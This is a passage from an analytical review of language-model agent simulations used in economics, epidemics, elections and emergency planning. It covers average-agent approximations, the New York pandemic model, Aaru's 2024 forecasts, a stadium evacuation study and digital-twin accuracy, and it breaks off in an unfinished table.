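This kind of detail can be wrongly blamed for disagreements between models. After 2001, Kaplan, Craft and Wein modelled a smallpox attack with equations and recommended vaccinating a whole city, while Halloran and colleagues used an agent model and recommended vaccinating only the contacts of infectious people. Halloran and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the equations' assumption that everyone is alike and mixes evenly. Kaplan and Wein then ran the equations with the agent model's vaccination rates, population and number of initial infections, and closely reproduced its results.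 They concluded that the choice of parameters explained the disagreement.

Rahmandad and Sterman also argue that modellers with a limited budget who represent every person separately tend to leave out something else, such as the limits on vaccination capacity or the way public fear changes who meets whom. Agent models can include these feedback effects, but in practice the budget runs out. The recent S²-MAS, for example, has 12 million households but a fixed interest rate. In Dewberry Hollow, adding one crude feedback loop, in which newspaper reports affected whether people left home, turned an epidemic that reached almost everyone into a longer and smaller one. I would not expect an exact map of contacts to make up for leaving that loop out.

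### One average agent instead of a thousand

In a preprint, Itkin asks the same question about language-model agents. He takes a few hundred to a few thousand prompts from an existing simulation, collects a language model's answers, fits a formula with two to twelve parameters to those answers, and replaces every agent with the formula. The result is an average-agent model, which runs on a laptop with any number of agents. For EconAgent, the simulated economy of 100 households, he used six parameters for the decision to work and six for spending. Collecting 3,000 decisions from DeepSeek cost 44 cents.

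Whether an average-agent model can replace the language-model agents depends mostly on what each agent sees. If every household reads the same inflation rate, differences between households average out, and the average-agent model's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of N, the number of agents. For example, if individual responses scatter by 0.5 around the average, the error is around 0.05 with 100 agents and 0.005 with 10,000. This error is the average-agent model's distance from the language-model society, not from real people.

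Now suppose that each household misreads inflation a little, some too high and some too low. Let A be the population's average response to the signal, such as the share of money it spends, and let σ be the spread of the misreadings. The misreadings cancel out if A is a straight line, but not if it is curved.

Take a slope A' of 0.5, a curvature A'' of −0.8 and a σ of 0.1. A household that reads the signal 0.1 too high responds by 0.5 × 0.1 − ½ × 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.046 more than the average agent. One that reads it 0.1 too low responds by 0.054 less. Together they come out 0.004 below the average agent, and this bias, ½A''σ², stays the same however many households there are. The error due to chance has a spread of A'σ/√N, or 0.05/√N, and keeps shrinking. The two are equal when √N is 0.05/0.004 = 12.5, so N is about 156. Itkin writes this population size as

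N* = 4A'² / (A''²σ²)

With 16 agents, the average-agent model's expected error is about 0.010. It falls to 0.005 with 156 agents and 0.004 with 2,500, and is still 0.004 with a million.

An error of 0.004 in a spending share is 0.4 percentage points, which would hardly matter in most forecasts. It matters even less in a policy experiment, because the same bias affects the runs with and without the policy, and largely cancels unless the policy moves people to a more sharply curved part of the response. A modeller who knows σ can also subtract the 0.004. Beyond N*, extra agents stop improving the uncorrected average agent, but this alone is a weak reason to pay for a language-model call per household.

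The curvature that Itkin measured varied widely. For DeepSeek's spending decisions, N* was about 25,000. For its decisions to work, which level off sharply, the formula gave about 29, and the error in the share of people who work stayed at 1.8 percentage points from 100 agents to 3,200. An error that size could hide many of the effects a planner would look for. Estimated directly from simulations, N* ranged from about 140 to about 100,000 across models from five laboratories. This method gave about 140 for the same DeepSeek answers that gave 29 by the formula, so N* is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

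Misreadings cause larger errors when people share them. Suppose a million people live in five communities, each with its own distorted version of the news, with the other numbers as before. Everyone in a community errs together, so there are only five independent errors, and the average-agent model is off by about 0.018, as it would be with five people. Adding people doesn't reduce this error, but using one average agent per community does. In Itkin's tests, that repaired the error for all but one of 13 sets of answers. A social network's recommendation algorithm can therefore determine whether the average-agent model works. OASIS, the simulator of online interaction, offers one ranking that everybody sees and another feed that depends on a user's interests. Itkin's average-agent model matched the first and failed on the second.

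When agents respond to particular neighbours, the error depends on the network and can grow with the population. In Smallville, 13 of the 25 characters heard about the Valentine's Day party and 5 came. Itkin replaced the characters with two formulas, one for the chance of passing on the invitation and one for the chance of attending. With about six acquaintances per character, an average of 11.4 heard about the party and 4.5 came. But he didn't have Smallville's actual network of acquaintances. About 7 characters heard when each had four acquaintances, about 19 when each had ten, and all 25 when everyone could talk to everyone.

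Dewberry Hollow is an easy case by this standard, since its residents read one newspaper and meet at random. Itkin collected 462 answers from DeepSeek to the prompt that Williams and colleagues had used, fitted a curve for staying at home, and put it into ordinary epidemic equations. With this feedback, the peak was a seventh as high and the epidemic lasted about twice as long. A highly infectious virus produced one wave, while a less infectious one produced several. The feedback model thus reproduced the published pattern, using a response curve fitted to a language model's answers. The 80 hours of simulating residents seem to have added nothing more about the shape of the epidemic. The simulation did record who stayed at home and the reasons the language model gave, which matter for questions about particular groups.

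Itkin also used the low-compute model to examine EconAgent by switching behaviours on and off. Households that toss a coin to decide whether to work give a correlation of −0.998 for Okun's law, stronger than EconAgent's −0.92, which confirms that the law comes from the bookkeeping. The Phillips curve does depend on behaviour, but perhaps not mainly on spending. In Itkin's copy, households that spend less when unemployment is high produce a correlation of about −0.43 at most, which falls short of EconAgent's −0.62, while households that work more when prices rise can reach −0.80. The correlation also depends on the number of households. With the same fitted DeepSeek behaviour, it went from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500, so the published figure partly reflects the choice of 100 households.

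The method did not fully work for one simulation, TwinMarket, a stock market with language-model investors that reproduces the frequent extreme price moves of real markets. Itkin's fitted traders followed trends and copied their peers, but prices in his simple market had no more extreme moves than a bell curve would give. Extreme moves appeared when he made each trade move the price more. The size of that effect is set in the market's code, so he could not have learned it by questioning the investors.

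Itkin lists several weaknesses in his work. He fitted most of the formulas to answers from one language model and never ran the original simulations with their original models, so he matched patterns more than published numbers. He wrote down predictions before testing them but stored them together with the results, so outsiders can't verify which came first. The formula for N* also covers only a single step, and over many steps a small error can grow if the simulated society amplifies it. The square-root rule and the effect of curvature are standard mathematics, so these weaknesses don't affect them, but which of the two applies to a given simulation depends on his measurements.

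### Language models inside other models

Some researchers use a language model for one part of a simulation and keep existing methods for the rest. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduces Concordia, a software library in which language-model agents state what they want to do and a referee program works out what happens. The referee can use any existing modelling technique for the physical parts, such as a feedback model of a town's housing.

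*Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of GPT-4 as a public institution that has to steer meat production to a target by taxing it. The institution is connected to CRAFTY, an existing agent model of European land use in which land users compete to produce food and other goods. At intervals, the program gives the language model the gap between supply and target, along with past gaps and taxes, and asks it to choose one of eleven tax changes, numbered from −5 to 5. The tax alters what land users earn, CRAFTY runs on, and the next gap goes into the next prompt. This is a balancing loop with a delay, in which the language model replaces the rule a feedback modeller would write for setting the tax.

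Zeng and colleagues compared four versions of this institution with having no policy and with the best sequence of taxes found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the most successful of many trial policies. All four language-model versions did better than no policy and worse than the optimum, and the version that could learn from its own experience did best of the four. The models often changed taxes in small steps or waited before acting, which Zeng and colleagues regard as promising because real governments do the same. A realistic model of a government need not reach the optimum, so judging this one would require comparing its choices with an actual government's record of tax decisions. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) gives AI agents the same role in an epidemic.

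How a model generates people's decisions can change its overall outcome. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems*, simulated a century of farming and fishing along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Farmers decide each year how many fields to irrigate. Water taken upstream doesn't reach the farms downstream or the lake at the river's end, where some of the farmers also fish. Every version of the model uses the same equations for water, crops, fish and money, and only the method for generating the farmers' decisions differs.

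In the first version, farmers follow written rules based on last year's yield and river flow. In the second, a language model plays each farmer. The third and fourth use game theory, which looks for a set of choices that no player could improve on alone. In one, a language model sets up the game and picks the strategies itself. In the other, an expert corrects the game and conventional software solves it. Shi and colleagues found very different collective behaviour across the rule-based, language-model and game-theoretic versions, which they take as a reason to use several methods. Relying on only one is risky, because the river equations were identical in every version and the farmers of the Amu Darya cannot have behaved in all these ways.

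Telling the language model to be altruistic, rational or balanced changed the farmers' behaviour less than changing the payoffs in the expert-guided game, for example through a tax on harm done to others. This matters for policy experiments because a reader can calculate the effect of a tax written into a payoff, but has to run the model to find the effect of a sentence in a prompt.

A language model can also help build a feedback model that then runs without it. Botello, Llinas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automating System Dynamics Modeling*, gave GPT-4o three stories from a system dynamics textbook, each illustrating a standard pattern, and asked it for the variables, causal links and feedback loops. In "Fixes That Fail", a quick remedy eases the symptom but worsens the problem, much as Forrester thought cheap housing did. In "Limits to Success", growth runs into a constraint, and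 in "Tragedy of the Commons", people exhaust a shared resource.

GPT-4o recognised two of the patterns under all five prompts that Botello and colleagues tried. It usually mistook "Limits to Success" for the similar "Growth and Underinvestment" until they added definitions to the prompt. Without the definitions, it also invented variables the story didn't need, and with them it invented unneeded links and loops. They scored the loops by comparing the number of each type with the number in the textbook diagram. A perfect match scores 1. If the textbook has one reinforcing loop and one balancing loop, a diagram with three reinforcing loops and one balancing loop would score ½ × (−1 + 1) = 0. Even with the definitions, GPT-4o did not fully reproduce two of the three textbook diagrams.

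These short stories were each written to illustrate a single idea, and GPT-4o's training data may have included them, so a real city would be much harder. The diagrams contain no numbers, and someone still has to decide which quantities accumulate and how strongly each affects the next. But anyone who knows the city can spot a wrong arrow in a diagram.

### Choosing between them

Larooij and Törnberg argue in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that language-model simulations lack both the simplicity of formal models and the empirical grounding of data-driven ones. The costs in the table come from the simulations above, and the entries about inspection assume the modeller has published the code and prompts.

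| Kind of model | What it represents well | What it assumes | What it costs | How easily readers can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback model | Totals, delays and slow accumulation, with many loops at once | People within a group are alike and mix evenly, and the modeller's response curves are right | Seconds of computing, plus the modeller's time | Easily: every equation and curve is on the page |
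| Rule-based agent model | Networks, differences between people, chance events | The written rules describe how people act | Many repeated runs, often at the expense of breadth | Every rule is readable, but its combined effects take work to trace |
| LLM-agent simulation | Responses to situations described in words, and differences between personas | The language model responds as the people would | About $30 for EconAgent's 100 households over 20 years; about 80 hours for 1,000 residents of Dewberry Hollow | Prompts and answers are readable, but the process that connects them is not |
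| Average-agent model | Totals in a language-model society whose agents respond to shared information | One fitted response can stand for everyone, and the language model's answers are right | From under a dollar to a few dollars of questions, then a laptop | Easily: a formula with two to twelve parameters |
| Hybrid with language-model decisions | Physical and economic processes together with choices that are hard to write as rules | Both the coded equations and the language model's choices are right | Depends on how many decisions the language model makes | The coded part is readable, the decisions only through repeated runs |

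## Which policies have been tried out in these simulations, and with what results?

Researchers have used LLM-agent simulations to try out stimulus payments, a basic income and evacuation plans, and at least one company has used them to forecast elections. Most of these simulations reproduce past events or model hypothetical ones. A forecast published before the event is a harder test, because someone who knows the outcome can adjust prompts and parameters until the simulation reproduces it, without noticing how much the adjusting helped. The outcome may also be in the language model's training text, as it probably was for GPT-3.5 when EconAgent's households stopped working at the mention of COVID-19.

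### Basic income and a hurricane

AgentSociety (Piao and colleagues, 2025) simulates more than 10,000 language-model agents. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) lists AgentSociety's four case studies: political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whatever they earn) and outside shocks such as hurricanes. Some of these are easier to check than others.

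Phone location data show how many people travelled each day before, during and after a hurricane, so modellers can compare simulated travel with real travel. But any model in which people stay indoors during a storm will produce a dip and a recovery in travel. An emergency planner would learn more from a test of whether one evacuation order moved more people than another. Similarly, a social network could compare deleting inflammatory posts with suspending the accounts that spread them. The company has the records to see which works better, but outside researchers usually don't.

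Basic income is the most ambitious of the four. Governments and charities have run pilots that paid an income to a limited number of people. A modeller can pay agents with similar personas the same amount and compare their working hours and spending with those in the pilot. But a pilot leaves the rest of the economy as it was. In a universal scheme, taxpayers, including many of the recipients, have to fund the payments, which cost $1.2 billion a year for every 100,000 adults paid $1,000 a month. If many people work less, employers may have to raise wages, and landlords may raise rents once every tenant has more to spend.

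The reason to run a simulation is to capture these feedback loops, and a small pilot contains none of them. A simulation could therefore match every pilot and still be wrong about the policy's effects. A match would also be hard to interpret, because the language model may have been trained on the pilots' published findings.

### New York during the pandemic

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models*, simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers with AgentTorch, a framework for very large agent models. Each agent's age, gender, income and household come from census data, and agents meet at home, at work and elsewhere in the city. GPT-3.5 decides whether an agent isolates at home and whether it works. The prompt includes the agent's age, gender, area and income, the number of new cases nearby and the change since last month, the number of months since the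 pandemic began, and any stimulus payment. GPT-3.5 must answer yes or no and give a one-sentence reason.

Because many agents would receive the same prompt, the program sends each distinct prompt only three times and treats the share of "yes" answers as a probability. If two of the three answers are "yes", each agent of that type has a two-in-three chance of isolating. One weekly decision by the whole city takes about 400 queries. The probabilities are coarse, since three answers can only give 0, one-third, two-thirds or 1.

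Ordinary equations do the rest. An agent's chance of infection at each step is

1 − exp(−β × share of contacts who are infected and not isolating)

where β measures how easily the virus spreads. (The full equation also multiplies β by the agent's own susceptibility, which is 1 in this example.) Take a β of 3, within the range that Chopra and colleagues used for the Delta variant, and an agent with ten contacts, two of them infected. The chance of infection is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. If one of the two isolates, it falls to 26%. A second equation computes unemployment from the agents' willingness to work and the city's record of unemployment claims. The two are linked, because rising cases keep people from work, and fewer people at work means fewer infections there.

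The prompts contain the simulated number of cases, not the real one. This makes the test harder and more realistic, because a planner trying out a future policy would have no real case numbers.

Chopra and colleagues first compared the agents' decisions to work with official figures for December 2020 to March 2021, when the government sent $600 to each adult and another $600 for each child. With only demographic details in the prompt, the simulated changes in the workforce matched the real ones poorly. The match improved when the prompt also described the epidemic, and again when it mentioned the payment. But the full prompt produced a positive correlation in only three of the five boroughs, and three or more would be positive half the time by chance, so the borough count is weak evidence. The steady improvement with more information is somewhat better evidence.

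In the second test, they calibrated the model to infections and unemployment from December 2020 to April 2021, then used it to forecast infections for the next 16 weeks and unemployment for the next 80. They compared it with two alternatives. One had the same 8.4 million agents following written rules. The other had only 300 agents, each with its own queries to GPT-3.5, and they scaled its results up to the whole city.

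| Version of the model | Mean squared error, unemployment | Mean squared error, infections |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million agents, GPT-3.5 answers by type | 24.6 | 95 |
| 8.4 million agents, written rules | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| 300 agents with individual GPT-3.5 answers | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The square root of such an error gives its typical size, which for unemployment is about 5.0, 6.4 and 7.5, presumably in percentage points. Even the smallest of these is a large error for an unemployment rate. For infections, the version with answers by type was off by less than a fifth as much as the one with written rules.

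The models used for comparison were weak, however. The agents with written rules used the infection equation unchanged, so none of them stayed home when cases rose, and a model in which people ignore an epidemic will forecast it badly. Chopra and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative, a fitted curve for staying at home like Itkin's for Dewberry Hollow. The poor result for the 300 agents is also easy to explain, since each stood for 28,000 New Yorkers and a single infection counted as 28,000 cases.

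All of this had also happened before the simulation ran. Chopra and colleagues took their population from a 2022 survey, and they concede that nobody has yet solved the problem of language models having seen the relevant data in training. The model therefore had more information than a forecaster in April 2021, so the test is not strictly a backtest.

They then estimated how the stimulus payments affected work in each postal district, using a model calibrated only to whole boroughs. Planners would like estimates this local, but comparing the model with borough data cannot show whether the district estimates are right.

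They also used the model to study why the Omicron variant produced 5 to 20 times as many cases as Delta though it spread only two to three times as easily. When the prompt added 30 weeks to the length of the pandemic, fewer agents isolated and the Delta wave grew. When they gave Delta the transmissibility of Omicron, the wave also grew, but stayed smaller than the real Omicron wave. They conclude that pandemic fatigue made the Omicron wave worse. That may be true, but Omicron also infected many people with immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, and neither experiment varied immunity.

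### Forecasts published before a vote

Elections are a better test than epidemics because they have a fixed date and an official result, which can't be in a language model's training data before the vote. Aaru, an American company founded in 2024, builds simulated voters from census and other demographic data. It gives each voter hundreds of traits and the news such a person might follow, then asks how they will vote.

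*An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024), published on 4 November 2024, the day before the US presidential election, reported Aaru's probabilities for the seven battleground states. Aaru simulated each state with at least a thousand agents, which had access to news up to the Sunday before the vote. It had Donald Trump ahead in Arizona (73.3%), North Carolina (62.1%) and Georgia (61.8%), and Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan (63.3%), Nevada (53.4%), Pennsylvania (52.4%) and Wisconsin (50.9%). Trump won all seven states.

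Forecasters often grade such probabilities with the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome in each state, counting a Trump win as 1, and averages the results. Aaru's probability for Trump was 26.7 points too low in Arizona, which gives 0.267² = 0.07, and 63.3 points too low in Michigan, which gives 0.40. Its average over the seven states is 0.226. A forecast of 50% in every state would have scored 0.25, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Aaru also forecast three Senate races. It correctly favoured the Republicans in Montana and Nebraska, giving each a chance of more than 90%, and wrongly made Sherrod Brown a slight favourite in Ohio.

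Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reported that Aaru had got most of its predictions wrong. Co-founder Cameron Fink replied that a 53–47 forecast is not significantly different from 48–52, and that the company was within the margin of error. He is right that one election cannot refute a forecast so close to even, but for the same reason it cannot support his claim, in the same interview, that AI polling is more accurate than traditional polling. The seven states aren't seven separate tests either, because much the same national swing affected all of them.

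His appeal to a margin of error is a mistake, because a margin of error measures the chance variation in drawing a random sample of real people. Simulating more voters shrinks it but leaves the language model's biases in place, as with Light Society's billion agents. *AI polls are fake polls*, published on forecaster Nate Silver's election site Silver Bulletin, calls the term meaningless for a sample of AI agents.

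The site's own model, which relies on polls of real people, gave Harris a 48.2% chance of winning on 2 November, and Aaru gave her 50.5%. The gap may be so small because Aaru's agents read the news, which is full of polls before an election. If so, the simulation was partly repeating the polls it was supposed to replace. Two months earlier, according to Semafor, Aaru had projected that Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 points, but she lost it by about 1.5. Opinion may have moved in between, so this was not the same kind of forecast failure, but it does not suggest special foresight.

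### What the companies claim

Aaru now makes stronger claims. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Aaru's claim that it simulated the nearly 2 million people who voted in New York's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes, or 0.1% of 2 million, of the final count. A random poll would need honest answers from about 650,000 of those voters to have a margin of error that small, so the result would be astonishing if Aaru could repeat it. But the final count could mean the turnout, the winner's total or the winning margin. The figure of 2 million voters also fits the November 2025 general election better than that June's primary, in which about 1.1 million people voted. Aaru does not seem to have published the forecast before the vote, and a company that simulates many contests can pick its most accurate forecast afterwards.

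Aaru's other example is a wealth survey by its partner, the accounting firm EY, which spent six months questioning 3,600 people in 30 countries. When asked whether they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting, 82% said yes. Ned Koh, another Aaru founder, puts the real share at 20% to 30%. Aaru reran the survey with simulated people, without using the original answers, and about 40% said yes. That is 10 to 20 points above Koh's estimate, but far closer to it than the survey result.

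This result suggests that a language model might predict behaviour better than a questionnaire, because people predict their own behaviour badly and text about what they actually did could correct for that. The evidence is weak, though, since the retention rate was already available and the wealth-management press often warns that heirs leave their parents' advisers. A language model could have picked that up from its training text without simulating anyone. Silver Bulletin notes that a report by Aaru and EY contained two cases of simulated answers beating a survey, but no prediction made in advance.

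Koh also said that Aaru had tried to simulate individual decision-makers such as President Trump and Jerome Powell, the former head of the US central bank, but could not predict them accurately even with decades of their public statements. Many policies depend on what a few such people do next, so this failure matters more to a government than to a soft-drinks company.

Simile, the other well-known company in this business, grew out of the Smallville study, whose lead researcher, Joon Sung Park, is a founder. It raised $100 million in February 2026 and a further $200 million in July. Simile's *The Simulation Company* states that leading companies use its agents to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcome of lawsuits and "test policy changes". These may well be changes to a company's own policies, such as its returns policy, rather than a government's. *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026),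 a post by Index Ventures, which invested in both rounds, names the pharmacy chain CVS, Deloitte, Wealthfront and the polling company Gallup as customers but gives no figures on accuracy.

Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese overview of the industry, reports that Simile built 400,000 simulated customers for CVS, to help more patients take their medicines as prescribed. This project is well suited to a public test. CVS could have Simile forecast the effect of two reminder schemes, publish the forecast, assign real patients to the schemes at random and count the prescriptions they collect. A pharmacy chain could do this in months, whereas a government testing a housing policy has to wait years. As far as the public record shows, neither company has published such a trial, though their clients may have seen private ones.

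### What officials did with a simulation

The best-documented use by public planners did not involve a forecast. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for 16 months with a university's emergency preparedness team. The five officials who took part had planned mostly by adapting the previous year's plan and holding tabletop exercises, in which they talked through imagined emergencies. They were dissatisfied with these exercises. One described police officers looking at a map and promising to send three people somewhere, while nobody worked out how long it would take or what everyone else would be doing. Another complained that everyone in such an exercise is a "blank human" who behaves like everyone else.

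The first prototype had 100 agents playing students who received a lockdown announcement and discussed it online. The officials cared about rumours but saw little use in the simulation, because they couldn't compare it with a real emergency, when much of the talk takes place on private channels they can't see. So the researchers switched to the university's graduation ceremony, which happens every year in a stadium where the officials can watch the crowd.

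In April 2025 the researchers showed the officials a version with 500 agents. The officials immediately listed what was missing, including aisles, bottlenecks, volunteers who direct the crowd, and people who need a ramp. Later that month a version with 3,000 agents included these, and the officials used recordings of it to train volunteers for the ceremony in May. At the ceremony, the researchers saw that they had still not accounted for relatives and friends, who made up more than half of the people there. The worst crowding arose where students went to look for them. The final version therefore had about 13,000 agents, including families who try to leave together. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, determines where each agent wants to go and what it tells others, and written rules move the agent through the stadium.

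The officials trusted this version because its crowd took about 20 minutes to leave under ordinary conditions, as the real crowd did. This is a modest test, because the researchers had rebuilt the model after watching that same crowd. The group then simulated severe weather and a bomb threat, and measured how long 80% of the agents took to leave. In the severe-weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner cut that time by 23.0%. Moving the volunteers, the officials' first idea, made little difference. One official suggested an exit behind the stage, but the team dropped the idea because it helped less than the north-west exit in the simulation.

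This led to proposals to open the north-west exit, to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat is confined to one place, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The officials adopted the training and the separate procedures, and sent the exit to a feasibility review. A new exit takes longer to approve than a new training manual, which could explain the difference in speed. But the exit was the only proposal that relied on a number from the simulation. A good discussion might have produced the other two, and their value doesn't depend on whether the true figure is 23% or 10%.

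The exit's advantage also came largely from being next to the worst crowding. An older, rule-based evacuation model with the same stadium map might have found it too, but Li and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. None of the changes has been tested in a real emergency.

The officials first trusted the simulation for an ordinary departure, which they could check, and then for a bomb threat, which they could not. Li and colleagues recommend this progression as a way to build trust. It does get officials to use a simulation, but it doesn't show that the simulation is accurate in the new case. The model had some operational validity, in Sargent's sense, for ordinary departures from a stadium, but nobody knew whether it had any for an emergency evacuation.

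*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), the group's next system, has 12,278 agents and lets officials steer the simulation while it runs. They can move police, block an exit, rewrite an announcement, or go back to an earlier moment and try something else. They can also ask an agent why it went where it did. The program calls a small language model only when an agent's circumstances change, so most rounds take about a second. Five emergency professionals from the university team used it to plan for a tornado and for a gunman at the ceremony.

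In the simulated shooting, agents gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One of the professionals thought this unrealistic, questioned the agents and found that they were trying to agree with their companions before moving. Another noticed that the agents' answers sounded too much alike for 12,000 different people. The routine departure was therefore a poor guide to behaviour under extreme threat, which matters most to emergency planners.

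The professionals still found the system useful. In their individual sessions they ran 14 simulations and made 259 changes to them, usually by trying something, seeing what went wrong and starting again from an earlier point. Their most valuable discovery was that, under some conditions, people who need a ramp would have to cross the whole stadium, because only one exit had one. The team had not raised this in its tabletop exercises, though it is visible on a map of the exits, and in the earlier study an official had asked about the ramp after seeing all 500 agents move at the same speed. The simulation seems to have helped by showing particular people crossing a field with a gunman in it, which is harder to ignore than an item on a list.

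Li and colleagues sensibly say that WhatIf is for exploring scenarios and criticising plans, not for making calibrated forecasts. But the system also reports casualties and lets users compare runs side by side, and Li and colleagues themselves note that the group's joint session ended with the fewest deaths. Planners who see fewer deaths under one plan than another will find it hard not to treat that as a prediction. The study also had no comparison group, so the benefit could have come from the language model, from any animated map of a crowd, or from five experienced people spending an afternoon thinking hard about a shooting.

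The table sets these experiments beside one another. Only the 2024 election forecast was both public in advance and checkable afterwards.

| Simulation | Agents | Compared with | Error | Outcome known when it ran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York in the pandemic (AgentTorch) | 8.4 million | Official infections and unemployment | About 5 points for unemployment | Yes |
| US election, 2024 (Aaru) | 1,000 or more per state | Results in seven states | Brier score 0.226, against 0.25 for guessing | No |
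| New York mayoral vote (Aaru) | Nearly 2 million | Final count | Within 2,000 votes, by the company's account | Unclear |
| EY wealth survey (Aaru) | Not disclosed | Share of heirs who keep the adviser | 10 to 20 points | Yes |
| Graduation ceremony | About 13,000 | An ordinary departure of about 20 minutes | Judged by eye | Yes for the departure; no emergency has occurred |
| Tornado and gunman (WhatIf) | 12,278 | Professionals' judgement | Not measured | No such event |

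### Conditions for using simulations in policy

The workshop paper *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) argues that good intentions and technical skill are not enough to justify using such simulations for decisions that matter. An accurate simulation can help people with harmful aims. A crowd model that shows planners where an evacuation would fail shows an attacker the same thing, and a model of how immigrants respond to support programmes could help a hostile government plan deportations. An inaccurate simulation can mislead well-meaning officials, who would struggle to discover the error because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy they didn't choose.

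Luo and colleagues therefore propose three preconditions. The first is that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. Historical data about these groups partly records how institutions treated them. If a language model learns from records of a discriminatory housing market that certain families rarely apply for certain homes, a simulation will present that as the families' preference, and checking it against the same records will seem to confirm it. Luo and colleagues say that simulations that break behaviour down by race, income, immigration status or disability should have no significant role in policy unless the developers have checked them against what the communities report, calibrated them with those communities' participation and disclosed what they leave out.

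The second precondition is participation. The people a simulation represents should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds it, and should be able to contest the results. Comments on a finished model are not enough. Replacing consultation with simulated publics would be the opposite of participation, and it raises other problems too. The third precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and validated it. The commissioning body should not control the validation, and people affected should have a formal way to object.

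Planners could reply that the alternatives have not passed any stricter test. The university team's tabletop exercises relied on a "blank human", and after the smallpox scare of 2001, two respected epidemic models supported opposite vaccination plans because their parameters differed. Forrester drew the curves in his city model himself, without consulting tenants. If governments may use these methods, it seems arbitrary to demand consultation and outside validation only when the agents are language models.

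The reply is a good argument against singling out language models, but a weak one against the preconditions. A named responsible party, independent validation and a right to object would improve a feedback model just as much, and Forrester's would have benefited from all three. Simulations also differ from tabletop exercises, which produce the opinions of particular officials whom others can question. A simulation's result is a figure such as 23.0%, which can enter a report and become a starting point for later decisions after everyone has forgotten where it came from. Silver Bulletin describes how the news site Axios reported in March 2026 that a majority of people trusted their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the "people" were Aaru's agents.

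Applied strictly, though, the preconditions can exclude useful work. Disability is on Luo and colleagues' list, and neither study of the university's ceremony describes disabled students or relatives helping to design or check the agents that represent them. A strict official would therefore have to disregard what WhatIf showed about the ramp. That would be a mistake, because anyone can check the finding by walking round the stadium and counting the exits with ramps. The case for the preconditions is strongest for claims that people can't check without the simulation, such as the 23.0% figure for the north-west exit or the effect of a stimulus payment on one postal district.

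## Do the simulated people behave like the people they stand for?

All these experiments assume that a language model answers roughly as the person described in its prompt would. Researchers can test this without simulating a society, by asking real people and the agents that stand for them the same questions.

### What 85% means

Park, Zou and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They recruited 1,052 Americans, roughly representative of the country's adults, and used an automated voice interviewer to question each of them for two hours about their life and views. To simulate a person, a program puts the whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt with an instruction to imitate them. The people and their agents then answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey,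 a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour.

The reported accuracy was 85%, which is not the share of answers the agents got right. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants retook the survey two weeks later. Park and colleagues then divided the agents' agreement with the participants by the participants' agreement with themselves:

68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

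On 177 questions, the average agent matched its person's answer about 122 times, and the person repeated their own answer about 144 times. The reported 85% is the agent's score as a share of the person's. The agent was wrong on about 55 questions, twice as many as if 85% of its answers had been correct. PYMNTS, in *The End of Focus Groups?*, misread the figure as a share of correct answers when it told retailers that the agents had matched people's responses with 85% accuracy.

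Random guessing would have got 27% of the answers right. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same scale, or about 58% of answers correct. The two-hour interview thus added about 20 correct answers out of 177.

Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, but it makes the agents look closer to perfect than they are. Suppose someone gives their settled answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. If asked twice, they will give the same answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while an agent that always gave the settled answer would match them 90% of the time. That agent would score 0.90 / 0.82 ≈ 1.10, so 1 is not the maximum score.

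In a later revision, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The interview agents matched 69.4% of answers, hardly more than before, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the revision dropped 27 survey questions that resembled interview questions. Also giving the agents each person's answers to other survey questions added about three points. Three of the researchers, including Park, founded Simile between the initial analyses and the revision.

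The figures for MatrAIx (91.5%) and S²-MAS (74.6%) are not comparable with the 85%, because their developers did not divide them by people's own consistency.

### Digital twins of 1,784 people

In this field, a digital twin is a simulation of one particular person. A study covered in Science News in September 2026 found that such twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on (Gupta, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, 2026). The most thorough evidence for this is in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which Science Advances published in 2026.

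Peng and colleagues used a public dataset of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy and the sharing of misinformation, and 1,784 took part. They then gave GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it take the same studies as that person's "twin". They compared each person with their twin on 164 outcomes registered in advance.

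The two main measures were closeness and correlation. Closeness is 1 minus the average gap between a person's score and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range, so a 5 against a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 gives 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher than other twins.

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Closeness | Correlation |
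|---|---|---|
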